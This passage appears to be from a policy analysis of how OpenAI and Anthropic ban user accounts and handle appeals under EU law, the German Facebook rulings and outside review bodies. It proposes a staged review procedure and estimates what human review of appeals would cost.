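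The DSA protects any person or company that uses a service, under the definitions in the text published by the Council of the EU. The freelance translator could therefore invoke it over an account she uses for work. The EU directive on unfair contract terms, by contrast, protects only consumers.

### ChatGPT and Claude under the Act

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a category for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 185.6 million such users in the six months to September 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to fundamental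 rights.

The designation does little directly for a banned user. The rights to receive reasons, complain and seek outside review come from the articles on hosting services and platforms, and the Commission classified ChatGPT as neither. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the chat function does not necessarily search the web and that the Commission's plans for designating it separately, if any, are unclear. They argue that OpenAI may still have to include the chat function in its risk assessment as a "related system". If so, vetted researchers might be able to request data on bans, provided they could present wrongful exclusion as a risk to fundamental rights across the EU.

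Whether ChatGPT is also a hosting service depends on what it stores and for whom. Philipp Hacker and colleagues argued in 2023 that large generative models are not hosting services, because the model produces the text and the user only requests it. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, agree about the output but argue that ChatGPT does host prompts, which users write and expect to find again in their chat history. They also argue that the custom GPT part of the service is an online platform, because users can list their GPTs publicly.

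The argument that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores prompts is persuasive for someone who has kept years of work there, since storage is part of what she uses it for. Under the Digital Services Act, it would entitle her to a statement of reasons (Article 17), but not to complain under Article 20 about a ban over her chats, because they are not public. Someone banned over a GPT she had published would have a better claim to the full procedure.

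OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* already covers more than search. It includes the chat interface, GPTs, a developer forum and the video generator Sora, and says users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. In its report for 2024, OpenAI wrote that trained staff typically review the violations that lead to a closure, and that a person reviews appeals. These statements describe OpenAI's practice, which could change. In the 2025 data, OpenAI recorded warnings to users in the category for suspensions, so those figures need careful reading.

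Anthropic takes a narrower view of its obligations. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), which covers May to December 2025, says that only "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall within the DSA. For those features, Anthropic and its search supplier block web addresses that lead to illegal or prohibited material, and Anthropic also acts against accounts. Anthropic publishes the counts in templates separate from the report's overview. These exclude enforcement on the rest of Claude.ai, so they cannot show how many of the accounts Anthropic banned belonged to Europeans.

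Claude has not had ChatGPT's extra duties either. Anthropic calculated that it had "well below" 45 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to October 2025. The business has grown a great deal since then, so that calculation may be out of date.

Article 12 is the only rule here that might quickly improve how complaints are handled. OpenAI's contact point for EU users is an AI chat window, though it also lists a telephone number, and Anthropic's is a chat tool on its help site. Both could comply if a person takes over when a user asks for one, but a contact point that gave only automated replies would not.

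Data protection law may help the translator more than the DSA. Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can generally demand human intervention if software alone makes a decision that affects her legally or in a similarly significant way. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this to drivers whom Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud, and found that staff involvement was little more than symbolic. A freelancer who lost her main working tool could make a similar argument. She would have to show that the ban seriously affected her and that no employee had genuinely considered it, but the provider would hold the evidence on the second point.

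### What outside review has achieved

Platforms reverse many of their own decisions when users complain. The European Commission counted 165 million such complaints in the DSA's first two years, of which 30% succeeded. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* found that very large platforms fully or partly reversed 39.1% of the 45.3 million decisions for which they disclosed an outcome in their reports for the second half of 2025. These totals combine decisions about posts and product listings with decisions about accounts, so they are a poor benchmark for Anthropic's overturn rate.

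Users took only 14,989 disputes to outside bodies in that half-year, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints. These bodies decided 7,770 cases and ruled against the platform in 85.5% of them. That share probably overstates how often platforms were wrong, since a body may rule for the user just because the platform sent no evidence.

Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that handles disputes with Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller services. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions made from April 2025 to March 2026, 72% of which went to the user by default. Where the body could examine the material, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

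The results for closed accounts were much worse. The Appeals Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspensions but obtained the material it needed in fewer than 150. It overturned the suspension in about 35% of those cases. Platforms often said they could not find the offending post, or sent useless material such as the text of the user's profile. A default ruling formally favours the user, but platforms can ignore it, and the Appeals Centre lacks consistent data on how often they comply. Its decisions took 65 days on average.

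Like Anthropic's overturn rate, the 35% figure is not an error rate. The missing files are more important, because a right to outside review is worth little if the company can defeat it by withholding the evidence. The Appeals Centre also does not take disputes about chatbots, hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, so it could not have helped a European in the position of the San Francisco father who photographed his son for a doctor.

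### The German Facebook rulings

Germany's highest civil court required a fair procedure before the DSA existed. Facebook had removed two users' posts about migrants as hate speech and temporarily blocked parts of their accounts. On 29 July 2021 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that Facebook could prohibit speech that German law allows, but that its terms for enforcing the prohibition were invalid.

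The court weighed the users' freedom of expression against Facebook's freedom to run its business. It held that the terms were fair only if they committed Facebook to telling users about a removed post, at least afterwards, and about a planned account block beforehand. Facebook also had to commit to giving reasons, letting the user respond and then deciding again. It could skip the advance hearing only in narrow cases defined in its terms. Because Facebook's terms included none of these commitments, it had no contractual right to remove the posts, and the court ordered it to restore them.

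The rulings require the procedure to be in the contract itself, so a company that handles appeals fairly but doesn't promise to do so could still lose. Under that reasoning, it would be hard to defend a clause like the one Anthropic uses outside Europe, which disclaims any duty to give notice. A chatbot provider could argue that the cases concerned public debate, and that closing a private account restricts speech less. That argument is reasonable, but losing a work tool can harm a user more than being unable to post for a few days.

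German law also tests standard terms between businesses for fairness, though less strictly. The translator could use this test only if German law governed her contract, but OpenAI's addendum for commercial users specifies California law. She would probably have to challenge that provision before she could rely on the rulings.

### Proposals for AI accounts

No AI Lockout, a student-led campaign, demands that every AI company provide clear reasons for a ban, real human review, warnings where appropriate, access to data after a lockout, and a meaningful path back. The campaign began after Anthropic banned a Max subscriber in California, the father of one of the campaign's founders. He appealed and sent several more emails over three to four weeks. The final reply cited a violation of the Usage Policy without specifying which part.

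The campaign says he had no way to view or export his old conversations, although Anthropic promises on its help page that banned users on personal plans can export theirs. He may have missed the option, or it may not have worked. This version of events comes from his family, and Anthropic may have had a good, undisclosed reason for the ban, but the case is still fair evidence of how little the company told him.

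Other users have made similar requests. According to Pulse Augur, an automated news digest, a Reddit user has been gathering suspended EU customers of Anthropic to seek human oversight and the return of their accounts. The Reddit post is evidence of a grievance, but not of how many people share it.

Researchers had proposed most of these safeguards for social media years earlier. In 2018 the Dynamic Coalition on Platform Responsibility, a group within the UN's Internet Governance Forum, compared platforms' contracts and drafted best practices from them. Its working group, which included Suzor, wanted platforms to tell users the specific grounds for any adverse measure before taking it, with narrow exceptions, and to let users contest the measure before and afterwards. It also wanted platforms to set clear time limits and let users sue where they live. The Santa Clara Principles, which academics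 and digital rights groups issued the same year, added that companies should publish how many accounts they suspend and why.

No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources* found that OpenAI publishes figures on government requests and child safety reports but, unlike Anthropic, has no single public table of bans and appeals.

People who test AI models for flaws need a different protection, because their work can look like misuse. To find out whether a chatbot will explain how to make a poison, a researcher has to ask it. Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed two commitments for AI companies in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to close their accounts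 for doing that research. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

An attacker could claim to be a researcher, so under the proposal universities or other trusted bodies could vet applicants in advance. Companies could also review a suspension afterwards and restore the account if the research was genuine. Vetting in advance gives more certainty but favours people at well-known institutions. A journalist who finds a flaw by chance would depend on the later review. Neither commitment should protect someone who publishes a working method for causing serious harm before the company can fix the flaw.

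### A combined procedure

The European rules and the proposals fit together fairly well. The time limits below are illustrative.

1. **Warning.** For an ordinary breach, the provider names the rule and the conduct and gives the user seven days to answer before it closes the account.
2. **Emergency suspension.** If there is evidence of violence, fraud, child abuse or a hacked account, the provider suspends access immediately and sends its reasons within 24 hours.
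3. **Reasons.** The notice identifies the clause, the type of conduct, the approximate date and whether software made the decision. The provider may keep its detection methods secret.
4. **Data.** The user can download her files for 60 days, apart from illegal material and anything that would endanger another person.
5. **Appeal.** An employee who took no part in the ban answers her main points within 14 days, or within two working days if she shows that her income or health is at risk.
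6. **Outside review.** An independent body examines the evidence in confidence and makes a binding decision within 30 days. If the provider sends no evidence, the user gets her account back.
7. **Proportionate penalty.** A ban has an end date or a stated condition for return, except after the gravest violations.
8. **Research.** Good-faith testing under published rules is not a ground for a ban.
9. **Publication.** The provider reports bans by reason, appeals and waiting times, and an outsider checks a random sample.

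The warning comes from the German rulings, and the rule on missing evidence responds to the Appeals Centre's experience. Binding decisions go further than the DSA, but they are justified here because an AI user's case is private, so a company that ignored an advisory ruling would face little public pressure. A provider could still ban anyone who broke a valid rule, so the procedure does not create a duty to serve everyone.

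### One ban under three sets of rules

Suppose the translator lives in Germany and uses ChatGPT. Her client expects a chapter by Friday from a thriller in which a character builds a bomb. On Monday she uploads the chapter, which contains that scene. Software flags it, and OpenAI closes her account, telling her by email only that she violated the usage policies.

OpenAI's current European terms would give her little protection. The company promises advance notice but could probably make an exception for a suspected bomb-maker. She could appeal, but she would have no right to reasons or to an answer by a set date. If she lost, she would have to bring a claim in San Francisco, and any damages would be capped.

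EU law improves her position on paper, but it is unlikely to help her by Friday. If ChatGPT counts as a hosting service for her stored chats, OpenAI has to tell her which clause it applied and what facts it relied on, and she could then work out that the thriller caused the ban. If software alone made the decision, she could also demand human intervention under the GDPR, but a company normally has a month to respond to such a request. She could also complain to Germany's digital services regulator, which would pass a suitable case to Ireland, where OpenAI has its EU company.

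The combined procedure would also let OpenAI suspend her on Monday, because instructions for a bomb could be an emergency. By Tuesday she would know that the suspension was over weapons material in a file she had uploaded the day before. She could send the publishing contract and the surrounding pages and ask for an urgent review, which an employee would have to finish by Thursday. Meanwhile she could download the chapter and her glossary and carry on with another chatbot. She would still lose some time, and the reviewer might rule against her, for example if she had gone on to ask whether the bomb would work.

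### What the reviews would cost

Anthropic's users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026. If a person spent 20 minutes on each, the work would take about 133,000 hours. An employee who spends 900 hours reviewing cases in six months could handle 2,700 of them, so Anthropic would need about 150 reviewers. If each hour cost $50, including overheads, they would cost $6.6 million, or about 0.02% of the company's revenue for the first nine months of the year. Anthropic presumably has some reviewers already, so the extra cost would be lower.

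Reviewing all 11.4 million bans beforehand would be far more expensive. It would take 3.8 million hours and more than 4,200 reviewers, and would cost $190 million. Most of that time would go to accounts that spammers had opened in bulk. A provider could limit advance review to established accounts, such as those with a paid subscription or several months of normal use. The table's figures are based on the assumptions that these accounts make up 5% of bans and that a tenth of the people who lose an appeal go to an outside body that charges the provider $100 a case.

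| Type of review | Cases in six months | Reviewers at Anthropic | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every appeal | 398,000 | About 150 | $6.6 million |
| Established accounts, before a ban | 570,000 | About 210 | $9.5 million |
| Outside review | 35,600 | None | $3.6 million |
| Every ban, beforehand | 11.4 million | About 4,200 | $190 million |

The first three together would cost about $20 million per half-year. All the inputs except the numbers of bans and appeals are assumptions, and the 20 minutes affects the total most. An employee can recognise an obvious spammer in seconds but might need two hours to read a long conversation in a foreign language. The estimate leaves out software, management and the distress of reading violent material all day.

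Whether the money is well spent depends on how much a wrongful ban harms the user, a factor that also matters in the test US courts use for government benefits. A full human review of every appeal would cost about $160 for each of the 42,000 accounts Anthropic restored in that half-year. That is reasonable to protect a freelancer's working tools but too much for a free account opened yesterday, which is a reason to review established accounts more thoroughly.

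### Evasion, false appeals and delay

A provider might object that giving reasons would teach people how to avoid detection. In fraud cases, the provider can prevent this by naming the offence but not the signal that exposed it. A precise notice might be more useful to someone developing a biological weapon, because he could learn from it which line of questioning had attracted attention. The provider could then give him only the general rule and show the details to the outside body. That body should also check whether the secrecy was necessary, so that providers don't withhold details routinely.

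Fraudsters could also flood the system with appeals, since they can use AI to write plausible letters with almost no effort. Few banned users appeal now, but more would if they expected a person to read their letter. If appeals rose fivefold, reviewing them would take about 740 employees and $33 million per half-year. Providers could reduce the load by grouping linked accounts into one case, dealing with established customers first, and asking for proof of identity where they suspect automation.

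The DSA already lets platforms stop processing complaints from people who often submit manifestly unfounded ones, provided they warn them first. Maynard counted 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, over 1.5 million of them at YouTube. Platforms can therefore block abusive complaints on a large scale, but they may not always suspend the right people, because the company whose decision is being challenged also decides whether the challenge is unfounded. For this reason, platforms should always review a user's first appeal, however weak it looks.

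The objection about delay is strongest where lives are at stake, but the emergency suspension mostly resolves it because the provider locks the user out immediately and keeps them out until someone has reviewed the case. The seven-day warning applies only to lesser breaches, such as building a small competing app. Providers will sometimes mistake a dangerous user's breach for a lesser one, and that user could do harm during the week. They can reduce that risk by blocking the suspicious type of request while the user prepares a response.

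Fair procedure can also protect the people whom a user threatens. Under the DSA, someone who reports illegal material to a platform can challenge its refusal to act and take the dispute to an outside body (Article 21, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). When users told the Appeals Centre Europe that a platform had wrongly left material up, the Centre agreed in 63% of the cases it could examine. A similar right for AI services would have let Doe take her complaint to an outside body when, by her account, OpenAI stopped replying to her report.

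The right is useful only if companies answer reports. In September 2025, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and used OpenAI's Digital Services Act (DSA) form to report harmful answers from ChatGPT about suicide and eating disorders. CCDH published the results as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The test was small, and OpenAI could argue that the DSA's reporting rules do not cover text its own model writes. But someone who uses such a form to report a stalker needs a deadline for the reply as much as a banned user does.
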